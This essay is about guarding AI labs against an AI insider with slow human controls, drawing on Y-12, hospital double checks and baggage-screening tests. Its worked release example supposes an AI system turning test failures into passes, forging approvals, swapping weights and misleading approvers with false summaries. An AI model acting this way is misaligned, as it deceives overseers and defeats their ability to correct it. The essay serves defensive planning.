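A call-back establishes who is speaking, but the speaker may be mistaken. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a bank lost nearly €100 million after its chairman came to believe he was talking to a lawyer. If an employee had called the chairman to confirm a payment, the call would have reached him on the right number, and he would presumably have confirmed it in good faith, so someone needed to call the lawyer to detect the scam.

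An engineer who calls a manager to confirm a training run may reach someone who has read only an AI system's summary. Also calling a colleague who read the same summary makes the order look safer but adds no evidence.

The engineer can improve the check by taking ten seconds to ask the manager, "Which results did you look at yourself?" If the manager only read a summary, the engineer has confirmed the manager's identity but not the test results, and someone should compare the summary with the raw results before the run starts. People often remember a good summary as though they had seen the evidence, so the question works better when the manager has to name a particular file or test that the engineer can then look up.

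A genuine manager who has been misled is also harder to resist than an impostor because the manager, unlike the impostor, welcomes the call-back, passes it and may then be annoyed at any further delay. For the most dangerous orders, the lab should therefore confirm the person and check the evidence in separate steps, and assign the evidence check to someone who doesn't report to the manager.

### Listening devices in offline rooms

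Meeting in person keeps a conversation away from the lab's computers, but someone can still bug the room. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the device had been there about two days and that its contents were encrypted. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October.

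The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to intercepting oral communications, and the trial should begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to a defence motion it quotes, prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for their theory that the engineer was stealing trade secrets. A judge granted bail of $1 million after questioning the evidence of espionage, as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. The case shows that somebody bugged a room at a leading AI lab, but not who did it or for whom.

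*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the engineer had used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. An AI insider could probably look up the same information and might pass it to a human accomplice. A lab can make this information less useful by choosing the room for a sensitive meeting at the last minute and leaving it out of the calendar.

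The room's ordinary equipment is a more immediate worry than a hidden recorder, because an AI insider could use the recording only if someone uploaded it to a computer the AI can reach. A conference television with a camera and microphone has a network connection, and in many offices an AI system already transcribes what it picks up. Staff who leave their phones outside but talk in front of that television are still within range of a networked microphone.

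A room for confirming critical orders needs little more than a table and chairs. A bare room is quicker to search, and it has no television with a USB port that could power a hidden recorder. Someone should still search it, since a battery-powered recorder can be hidden under a chair. Participants can limit what an undiscovered microphone would pick up by pointing to a line on a printed page instead of reading it aloud, and by exchanging new codes in sealed envelopes. If a device is later found in the room, they should replace any code word spoken there.

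## What the controls cost and which lab decisions can bear them

A bare room, a bound book and a printed phone list cost almost nothing. But the controls also take up the time of people who understand the work and delay everyone who has to wait for them. If the lab wants an air gap, the buildings and networks are expensive too. A lab that tried to protect every decision this way would stop making progress, so it has to choose a few.

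### The price of working in isolation

In May 2026 Anthropic said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of its own isolation project from May to September so that staff could work on many smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good.

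By October Anthropic had built prototype environments that imitate its main workflows under extreme security. It runs workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It did not focus on matching physical security, so the prototypes may show how much slower people work on an isolated network, but not how much time they would lose to escorts, searches and shielded rooms. The company's roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, though the public version omits some details for security reasons.

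Anthropic now plans to put some inference systems into isolated environments in the near future. That is a much smaller step than moving its researchers onto an isolated network, so the doubts it expressed in May may still apply. The company also considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and a network that takes two years to build would not be ready by then.

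Isolation may be most disruptive for a lab that trains one model at several sites. Under the SL5 draft, anything too large for the capped connection has to leave the enclave on an encrypted drive, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make training across sites infeasible. During training, each group of chips computes small corrections to the weights and shares them with the other groups. If they share every ten seconds, that is 8,640 exchanges a day. The draft's speculative alternative is one exchange a day on physical media.

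Less frequent exchanges can work, at least on a small scale. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on separate groups of chips that shared corrections only every 500 steps. At ten seconds a step, that is about every 83 minutes. A daily courier would make the gap about 17 times as long. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask for ideas.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building full-scale data centres to this standard would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the US government to own them and to start with small prototypes that run models but do not train them from scratch. The estimate is rough, and a lab can't use it to work out how much extra the security would cost, because it doesn't separate that from the cost of the data centres, which would run to billions anyway.

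### Recounts and guarded rooms

Election officials have a better idea of what checking by hand costs. Wisconsin's recount of the 2016 presidential election cost about $2 million for nearly 3 million ballots, roughly 70 cents each. In 2020 Donald Trump's campaign paid $3 million in advance for a recount of about 800,000 ballots in two counties, roughly $3.70 each. Officials attributed the higher price partly to security and to the larger halls they needed during the pandemic. These were full recounts, and some counties used machines in 2016, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an audit.

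The number of ballots checked can affect an audit's cost more than the price of checking each one. At 70 cents each, checking the 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 batch audit would cost about $160,000. The more efficient method Stark proposed would have needed about 1,300 cards. Finding a particular card is slow, but even if it took two people five minutes per card, at $30 an hour each, the audit would cost about $6,500.

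Keeping two people in a protected room day and night takes nearly ten employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them after holidays and weekends. If we assume, for illustration, that each employee costs $250,000 a year, staff alone cost about $2.4 million a year. If the lab opens the room only during office hours and otherwise leaves it locked, alarmed and empty, it needs between two and three employees and pays less than $600,000 a year.

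### How many reviewers a lab would need

Suppose a lab's people and AI agents take 200,000 privileged actions a day (those that need more than ordinary access, such as reading protected files or changing someone's permissions), and the lab wants two people to spend five minutes each reviewing every one. That is 2 million minutes of review a day, or about 33,300 hours, which would take about 4,170 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day. Because agents also work at weekends, the lab would need more than 5,800.

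Suppose the lab makes 20 major decisions a week and has two people each spend two hours on every decision. That takes 80 hours a week, or two full-time jobs.

| What two people review (invented figures) | Time per person | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 privileged actions a day | 5 minutes | about 4,170 |
| All 200,000, in a hurry | 30 seconds | about 420 |
| A random 2,000 of them | 5 minutes | about 42 |
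| 20 major decisions a week | 2 hours | 2 |

The random sample is practical and would reveal a common fault, but it has a 99% chance of missing any single bad action. The hurried review is probably a worse use of reviewers' time, because people who have 30 seconds for each request will soon approve nearly everything. The workload also grows with the use of AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to an imaginary lab that uses AI coding agents. The researchers warn that as agents submit more code, the same number of reviewers can give each submission less attention.

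Waiting for an approval can cost far more than the reviewers' time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for a day wastes $4.8 million. Two people who each spend two hours on the approval, at $150 an hour, cost $600. The lab should therefore schedule the approval for the week before the chips become free.

### Which decisions to slow down

A simple formula gives a rough idea of when a check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a request is bad, *q* the chance that the check catches a bad one, and *H* the harm that a bad one would do, in dollars. If *L* is the cost of the reviewers' labour and *D* the cost of the delay, the check is worthwhile when

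p × q × H > L + D

Suppose one large training run in 1,000 is bad, a bad run does $1 billion of harm, and the check catches half of the bad runs. The check is worth an average of $500,000 per run, which justifies $600 of labour but not leaving the chips idle for a day. For a routine code change, suppose one in a million is bad, a bad change does $1 million of harm, and a quick review catches one in ten of them. The review is worth an average of ten cents per change, but would cost $25 if two people spent five minutes each on it.

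All these inputs are guesses, and nobody knows *H* for the worst outcomes. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found, because estimates based on public information would look more solid than they are. The formula is more useful for showing which features of a decision make a slow check worthwhile.

The decision should have high stakes, so that *H* is large, and be able to wait, so that *D* is small. A few facts that a person can check without the AI should be enough to describe it, because otherwise *q* will be close to zero however long the reviewers spend. The decision should also be rare, which the formula leaves out because it considers one decision at a time. A lab has a limited number of people who can judge a training run, and they will pay less attention to the hundredth request of the week than to the first.

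The table ranks six kinds of decision by how well they suit slow controls.

| Decision | Rare? | Grave? | Can it wait? | A few facts? | Checkable without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Starting a large training run | Yes | Yes | If planned early | Partly | Partly |
| Granting permissions | Powerful ones | Powerful ones | Usually | Yes | Yes |
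| Shutting a model down | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Routine code changes | No | Seldom | Seldom | No | Seldom |

Moving weights ranks first among the decisions that can bear these controls because a person can check nearly everything about it by looking: which file is on which drive, who is carrying it and where it is going. The reason for the move is harder to check, so the person who approves it should hear the reason from a colleague who needs the file, not read it in a request that an AI system may have written. Moving weights would no longer rank first if the lab trained across several sites and sent weights between them by courier. Five sites each sending one drive a day would make 35 transfers a week, and the guards would soon stop looking closely.

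Release ranks above starting a training run because people can test the finished model. Before a run begins, they can check its code, settings and size, but the training data is too large to read.

Most permissions are too minor for a two-person check. The exceptions are the few powerful ones, which belong in the lab's paper records. A lab can reduce the number of difficult cases by withholding permissions that the AI system doesn't need. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes finding these by giving a system a realistic test and identifying which permissions it would need to act on its wrong answers but not on the right one.

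The worked example is a hypothetical assistant that handles secret documents, some of which have lines with no classification marking. The assistant has ten permissions, including one to edit the notes and one to summarise unmarked lines. Removing those two blocks all the wrong answers and still lets the assistant suggest markings for a person to confirm. However, a test can reveal only the mistakes that the system makes during it.

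Shutdown is rare and serious, but it can't wait. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop command that comes too late because the lab's procedure delays it, even though the person responsible correctly saw the need. They also noticed that the public documents they studied name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. If one person can stop a model, the lab can keep the slow procedure for restarts. Restarting would rank near the top of the table, since it is just as rare and can usually wait until morning.

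Routine code changes are poorly suited to these controls by every criterion. Thiergart and colleagues accept this and do not require full human review of code that stays on the confined machines outside the enclaves, so staff can reserve careful review for code that is about to enter an enclave.

### Two weeks already set aside

Anthropic recently added a delay to one decision that fits these criteria. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the wait on 30 November as an experiment. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

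The wait also leaves time for slow controls, which add no further delay once the wait is in the schedule. Two people have 160 working hours in a fortnight. They can record the hashes of the new weights on the first day, then repeat some of the safety tests on an isolated machine over the following days and compare the raw results with the report.

Staff could also use the fortnight to retune the monitors before the new model starts work on its successors. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a lab replaces one model with a better one, the agents' behaviour changes overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

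The wait covers only research into capabilities, so the new model could presumably do other work inside the company during it, such as safety research or writing code. If so, it could misbehave on the second day. Anthropic has dealt with this risk separately at least once. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei called such delays costly, but they show that a leading lab can delay its largest decisions.

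A 14-day wait for each new model is shorter than Amodei thinks the law should require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates for both waits from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its modelling, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain. Fourteen days is plenty of time to check one model, even if the wait barely slows the field.

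### One release from test result to launch

Suppose a lab hopes to release a model on Friday. On Monday, two engineers test it on a machine that the lab's other AI systems cannot reach. They give it 500 office-assistant tasks and score whether it hides a mistake from its user. It does so in 30 of them. Before any AI system writes about the results, the engineers save the raw answers to a write-once disc and print the scores. They also copy the hashes of the results, the weights and the settings into the bound book.

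On Tuesday, an AI system drafts the report. The second approver and a colleague check every score in it against the printed list, one reading aloud and the other ticking, which takes 25 minutes at three seconds a score. If the AI system has turned 27 of the failures into passes, they will find the changes, but they can't tell from the scores whether the model recognised the test and behaved well on purpose.

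The manager interviews the engineers on Wednesday while the second approver reads the raw answers. The two approvers each write down a decision before they talk to each other. Both approve, so they sign a page in the book listing the hashes of the weights and settings.

On Thursday, the release engineer sees an approval in the lab's software. To check it, the engineer looks for the signed page, then calls the manager on the number in the printed list and asks what they approved and which results they looked at. If the AI system had created the approval, there would be no signed page, and the manager would know nothing about it.

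On Friday, two people compute the hashes of the files the computers are about to load and compare them with the hashes in the book. If anyone has swapped the weights since Wednesday, the hashes won't match and the launch stops. The lab could catch a later swap with something like Anthropic's prototype for inference verification.

| What the AI system does | Who catches it | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
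| Changes failures to passes in the report | The second approver | The printed scores |
| Creates a false approval | The release engineer | The missing page and the call to the manager |
| Swaps the weights after approval | The two people at the launch | The hashes in the book |
| Argues falsely that the failures don't matter | Possibly nobody | Nothing, because every record is genuine |

The whole procedure takes about 11 hours of work, not counting the time to run the tests. The approvers spend four of those hours, and record-keeping takes most of the rest. Making twenty decisions a week this carefully would therefore take five or six full-time people instead of two, which a large lab could still afford.

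The AI system could get past all these people without altering the records. It might report the correct figure of 30 failures but argue that they don't matter, because each of those tasks contained an odd instruction that no real customer would give. The second approver would check the tasks and find the odd instruction in every one. But thousands of customers actually give such instructions every day. The approvers don't know this because they learn about customers from summaries that the AI system writes.

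The approvers agree to the release. The argument for it is hard to resist because careful people often argue, sometimes rightly, that a model's behaviour in an artificial test won't carry over to ordinary use. The scores match the printed list, the signatures are genuine, and the manager answers the release engineer's questions truthfully. On Friday the computers load exactly the weights the approvers chose.

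Carlucci and colleagues describe a related weakness in code review. When an AI agent submits code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent said, without asking whether it should. They think this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, but they worked from public documents and did not observe reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple precaution is for the second approver to read the 30 failures and write down what they seem to mean before opening the AI system's report.

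The lab can also decide before the test how many failures will block a release, and write the number in the book. With a limit of ten, the AI system in the example would have to persuade people to break their own rule, which is harder than persuading them to interpret a result generously. But an AI system that helped plan the tests might have argued for a higher limit months earlier.

The most direct defence is to find the claim that the conclusion depends on and check it through a separate channel. Here someone could call 20 customers and ask them to read out the instructions they gave the model that morning. If one customer in five gives the odd kind of instructions, the chance of hearing none in 20 calls is about 1%. But someone first has to notice that the argument depends on what customers do, and in a persuasive report that claim may seem the least in need of checking.

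### Workarounds and rivals

Slow controls could make a lab less safe if its staff find ways around them, as happened at the Saudi plant, where the key switch was left in "program". Carlucci and colleagues expect controls in an AI lab to weaken through many small adjustments that each seem sensible. Staff grant exceptions and don't withdraw them, or remove alerts that have never caught anything. The same pressure to get work done acts on every safeguard, so they all loosen together. Use of the bound book could weaken in the same way, starting with one urgent launch when nobody has time to compare the hashes.

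This objection is a good reason to keep the list of slow decisions short. People will put up with an awkward procedure twice a month, but they would evade it if they had to follow it twice an hour. The lab can also watch for the drift by tracking the number and age of exceptions, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest. If a lab has 40 exceptions that are each a year old, it has in practice changed its rules without deciding to.

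Preparing early should also reduce the temptation. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, recommends work that disrupts engineers little now, such as laying extra network cables or finding out which websites they would miss and downloading copies. The lab can also let engineers try a secure way of reaching the weights, complain about it and go back to the old way while someone improves it. If the lab waits until the danger is urgent, it will have to force the first version on everyone. The advice is plausible, but the post supports it with toy examples rather than results. The task force behind the SL5 draft similarly wants labs to be able to switch to full protection within six months of deciding to.

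The other half of the objection is that a careful lab will lose its lead to a careless one. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, and that it has too little reason to do so because most of the harm from a compromised system would fall on other people. Anthropic's other recent delay held up pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

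How much of its lead a lab loses depends on what has to wait. Suppose a lab makes six major decisions while it develops a model, and each check holds everything up for two days. The lab loses 12 days, or about an eighth of a three-month lead. It loses much less if other work continues during the checks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research goes on in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, such a delay gives the world little extra time, but a lab can also pause one step to inspect it without falling far behind. Moving fully to an isolated network would instead slow everyone down every day, and no lab has published by how much.

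Protecting its weights also protects a lab's lead, because a rival that steals them catches up at once. This gives the lab a competitive reason to control the movement of weights strictly. The lab has less competitive reason to check a release carefully, because it bears the delay while much of the benefit goes to the public.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too. He says that when recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the commercial race to the bottom is also very real. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and rivals might be more willing to copy a practice that attracts recruits than one that makes them work in a windowless room.

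Some readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) doubted that the six-week delay was a sacrifice. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed the chips for the next stage. Another defended the company's refusal to stop completely and unilaterally, arguing that if a careful lab has about an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have 60%, the careful lab makes things worse by dropping out. The percentages are guesses, and the argument doesn't apply to spending a week checking a release, because a lab that does so stays in the race.

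Amodei wants Congress to make waiting periods compulsory. A law covering every American lab would remove most of the disadvantage that a lab which waits has against its American competitors, but not its disadvantage against Chinese developers, whose models he says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

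## How a control creates false assurance, and how to test it

A lab that adds a slow control will usually want to relax other safeguards. It may give an AI system wider access because two people now approve its requests, or drop an older check that seems redundant. This is reasonable if the new control works about as well as the staff think. If the control is much weaker than they think, the lab can end up less safe than before.

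### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with a model, and the lab runs a check that catches 60% of tampering and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have been tampered with. The check would catch 30 of these and miss 20, and the 950 sound models would also pass. The chance that a model that passes has been tampered with is therefore 20 in 970, or about 2.1%.

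Staff who believe the check catches 99% of tampering would put the chance at about 0.05%, roughly forty times too low.

| Share of tampering the check catches | Chance of tampering after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

The mistake does harm only when somebody acts on it. Suppose the lab lets a model edit its training code only if the chance of tampering is below 0.1%. Because of the check, staff grant access they would otherwise have refused, even though the real chance of tampering is more than twenty times their limit.

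Dropping another safeguard can be just as harmful. If a manual inspection catches 80% of tampering and the lab replaces it with the new check, which catches 60%, the share that gets through doubles from 20% to 40%. If the lab kept both, and they failed independently, only 8% would get through.

A second clean result from the same check would cut the chance of tampering to about 0.8% if the two results were independent. But a check that never examines the altered file will miss the tampering both times.

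A clean result also gives no evidence about harms the check doesn't cover. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for a developer called RobotCorp with British government guidance on human insiders. The safety case assumes the AI is misaligned and relies mainly on monitoring and controls to detect any harmful action. The reviewers were surprised that it left out the AI's influence over employees and the chance that the AI would help someone else get into the company's systems. Even if RobotCorp's monitors worked perfectly, its managers would still know nothing about either danger.

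### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and was reputed to be one of the safest sites in the country. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way to the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. They hammered on its outer wall and defaced it with spray paint and human blood, but did not get inside.

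The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports three fences around the building. Bunn and Sagan count four in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), perhaps because they include one farther out.

The alarms worked, but the people responding to them did not catch the intruders. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though they were on the screen. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance, because workers often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to the car to surrender.

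A fixed camera covering that area had been out of service for about six months. According to the physics institute AIP, one of two failed cameras only needed to be switched back on, and technicians repaired the other within 24 hours. Bunn and Sagan add that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

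Managers had meanwhile given up other safeguards. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the site, said that planned cuts to security funding were mainly due to changes in the site's footprint and to better technology. In response to the planned cuts, the security contractor stopped nightly patrols inside buildings and reduced the roving ones. NNSA had also dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building. One official defended that decision by citing the building's own security features, while others attributed it to the budget.

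Headquarters received quarterly reports that rated the site's security highly, but these were based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. At a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) inquiry, Representative Loretta Sanchez said that the main contractor had drafted its own evaluation for the previous year. The contractor was rated "excellent" for security, which contributed to a $51 million incentive fee. Officials also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together.

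A May 2012 assessment had found the site very likely to detect intruders. It covered only the alarm system, and the alarms did go off in July. An AI lab could make the same mistake by testing whether its hash comparison reveals an altered file but not whether anyone then stops the launch.

### Ten assumptions about insiders

Bunn and Sagan's guide for managers of nuclear sites collects cases in which organisations misjudged their own staff, and warns against ten assumptions. Sagan, a political scientist, has warned that adding safeguards can make a system less safe.

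| Assumption | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| It can't happen here | Serving Pakistani military personnel took part in at least two attempts to kill President Pervez Musharraf |
| Vetting solves the problem | In 2004 robbers kidnapped the families of two Northern Ireland bank managers, who had to open the vault together |
| Someone will act on warning signs | A US Army psychiatrist who had defended suicide bombers received only positive reviews before killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
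| Insiders won't conspire | A group at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
| One strong safeguard is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they studied |
| Culture and morale don't matter | A Russian institute switched off a radiation monitor every Thursday because work next door set it off |
| Insiders don't know the defences | Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation |
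| People follow the rules | Guards at nuclear sites slept on duty or patrolled with empty guns |
| Only malice is dangerous | CIA director John Deutch handled secret files on a computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention is enough | A belief in "absolute safety" left the Fukushima nuclear plant poorly prepared for the accident in 2011 |

Most of these apply to an AI insider with small changes. Safety testing before deployment is a kind of vetting. A model that passes may still obey instructions an outsider plants later, just as an honest bank manager may obey a kidnapper. Low morale has no obvious equivalent in a model, but it still matters among the people who operate the controls.

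The result on seals applies to sealed envelopes and locked record boxes. Defeating a seal took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware shop, and the usual inspections would not have revealed the tampering. In typical use, some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones. An AI insider would need a person to open an envelope, so seals still make its task harder, but staff shouldn't treat an unbroken seal as proof that nobody has opened the envelope.

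Like Sagan's earlier work, the guide draws mostly on failures. Its main advice is "do not assume, always assess".

### How controls decay

A control that worked when the lab installed it may not work a year later. When a sensor broke at Y-12, the guards used what the site called a compensatory measure, such as sending an officer to look. Federal officials told the inspector general that they could not press the contractor to make repairs while such measures were in place. One said that some equipment might never be repaired because of the cost, which would make the temporary measure permanent.

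Predictable exceptions are especially dangerous. Everyone at the Russian institute knew they could carry something past the monitor on Thursdays. An AI system that reads a lab's maintenance tickets would also know when a control was off, or that staff had left a key switch in the wrong position, as they did at the Saudi plant.

Signatures can also become automatic. Hospitals provide good evidence of this because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Westbrook (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. In most double checks, the first nurse had already given the second information that could influence the second nurse's answer. These "primed" checks led to no fewer errors than a single nurse checking alone. A primed check is much like two managers approving a training run after reading the same summary.

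The wider evidence on double-checking is mixed. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020) reviewed 13 studies, and only one of the three high-quality ones found that it reduced errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) suggests that hospitals may use the practice so widely because nurses think well of it. If so, a whole profession has false assurance, although the failure of a badly performed check is weak evidence against a well-performed one.

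The decline does not show in the paperwork. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a completed record does not necessarily mean the second nurse checked independently. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants typically found or avoided six of eight hazards but did only one of the seven steps in the double check.

Equipment tests can become a formality too. At Y-12, technicians checked only that a device was sending a "feed", not that all its functions worked. One function was broken, and the inspector general thought that, if it had worked, it would probably have exposed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken. In a lab, an engineer might confirm that a log is receiving entries without checking that they match what the computers did.

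More specific instructions can slow the decline. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. Likewise, "Compare all 64 characters of the hash" is a better line on a lab's form than "model verified".

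### Planting false requests

The most direct way to find out what a check catches is to plant false requests and count how many get through. Many airports do this by adding stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real luggage. Under European rules, screeners who miss too many have to retrain.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of planted threat images. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of those images and estimated that 34% of planted images had visible flaws or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore partly measure how well screeners recognise a test. A lab's planted requests could have the same problem if they all come from the same account or never mention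 a real project.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated luggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people in laboratories, up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. These are extreme figures from different kinds of test. But bad requests should be very rare in an AI lab, so a reviewer who catches nine out of ten in a training course may catch far fewer at work.

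Planting more targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that was present in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets to the 250 real ones helped them find more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers planted it. A lab that plants only forged signatures will probably make its reviewers better at spotting forged signatures but not at spotting misleading summaries.

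Publishing the miss rate inside the lab lets staff replace their guess that the check catches 99% of fake requests with a measured figure. To be 95% confident that a check catches at least 99%, a lab would have to plant 299 fake requests and catch every one. If the lab makes 20 major decisions a week, or about 1,040 a year, more than a fifth of all requests that year would be fake. If it plants only 20 and catches them all, it can conclude only that the check probably catches at least 86%. A lab can't realistically verify a figure as high as 99% for its rarest decisions, so it shouldn't rely on one.

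The miss rate covers only the kinds of deception that the testers thought of. Someone who is not a reviewer should keep the list of planted requests on paper, out of the AI system's reach, and block any that the reviewers approve.

### Drills and mock attacks

Unannounced drills test what people do after a warning, the step that failed at Y-12. A tester could phone the night-shift engineer with a plausible order from the manager and note whether the engineer calls back on the printed number. In another drill, the tester could sound an alarm and time how long someone takes to reach the power disconnect. Drills measure whether the people on that shift know the procedure and follow it. They can't show whether those people would cut the power if doing so might ruin a real training run.

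Simple drills can reveal a problem, but they are of little use if nobody fixes it. Roth, then inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, sent auditors with no special training to test checkpoints at eight airports. He called the results, which were consistent across all eight, "disappointing and troubling". According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the agency that runs the checkpoints had already got similar results from its own tests.

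American nuclear plants hold larger tests called force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach the reactor's safety equipment and pretends to destroy it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors first walk around the site, study the guards' plans and try out attacks on a scale model. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving special forces personnel. During the exercise, one guard force fights the mock attackers with simulated weapons while another protects the plant as usual.

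In 2025 the guards' defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises and ineffective in two. In the remaining exercise, the attackers reached some of their targets but not enough to cause a disaster.

These exercises test whether guards, barriers and plans work together, which separate tests of each part can't show. But the mock attackers have only the equipment and tactics in an official description called the design-basis threat, so the 30 successes are no evidence about a stronger attacker. The inspectors also visit first, which limits surprise. The commission plans to stop running the exercises itself after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe one exercise that each plant conducts.

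Y-12's history is a reason to be cautious about that change. In June 2003 its guards won all four scenarios of a mock attack, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. The site's manager became suspicious, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the defenders had watched the simulations the day before. It called the results tainted. Current and former guards described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s and said that colleagues had smeared mud or Vaseline on the sensors that recorded simulated gunshots. The inspectors found these guards credible but had no documents to support their accounts, and two employees accused of involvement denied it.

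A month after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the test had gone to the contractors for comment, partly because federal officials at the sites often lacked the expertise to review it. Officers then passed it around, with the answers, as a study aid. They denied intending to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe.

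AI labs will face the same temptation, because the AI system may know the lab's software better than anyone and be the obvious choice to write a realistic test. The system should not help write, schedule or mark a test of the controls on itself.

### Tracing cables and working without AI

To trace cables, two people start at a supposedly isolated machine and follow every cable by hand to its other end. They draw what they find before looking at the official network diagram, which the AI system may be able to edit. If a room has 500 cables and each takes two minutes, the job takes the pair about 17 hours. Their drawing shows which wired connections existed that day, and might reveal that an environment is online when staff believed it was offline. It doesn't show wireless links or what passes through a permitted connection, and it is out of date as soon as someone plugs in another cable.

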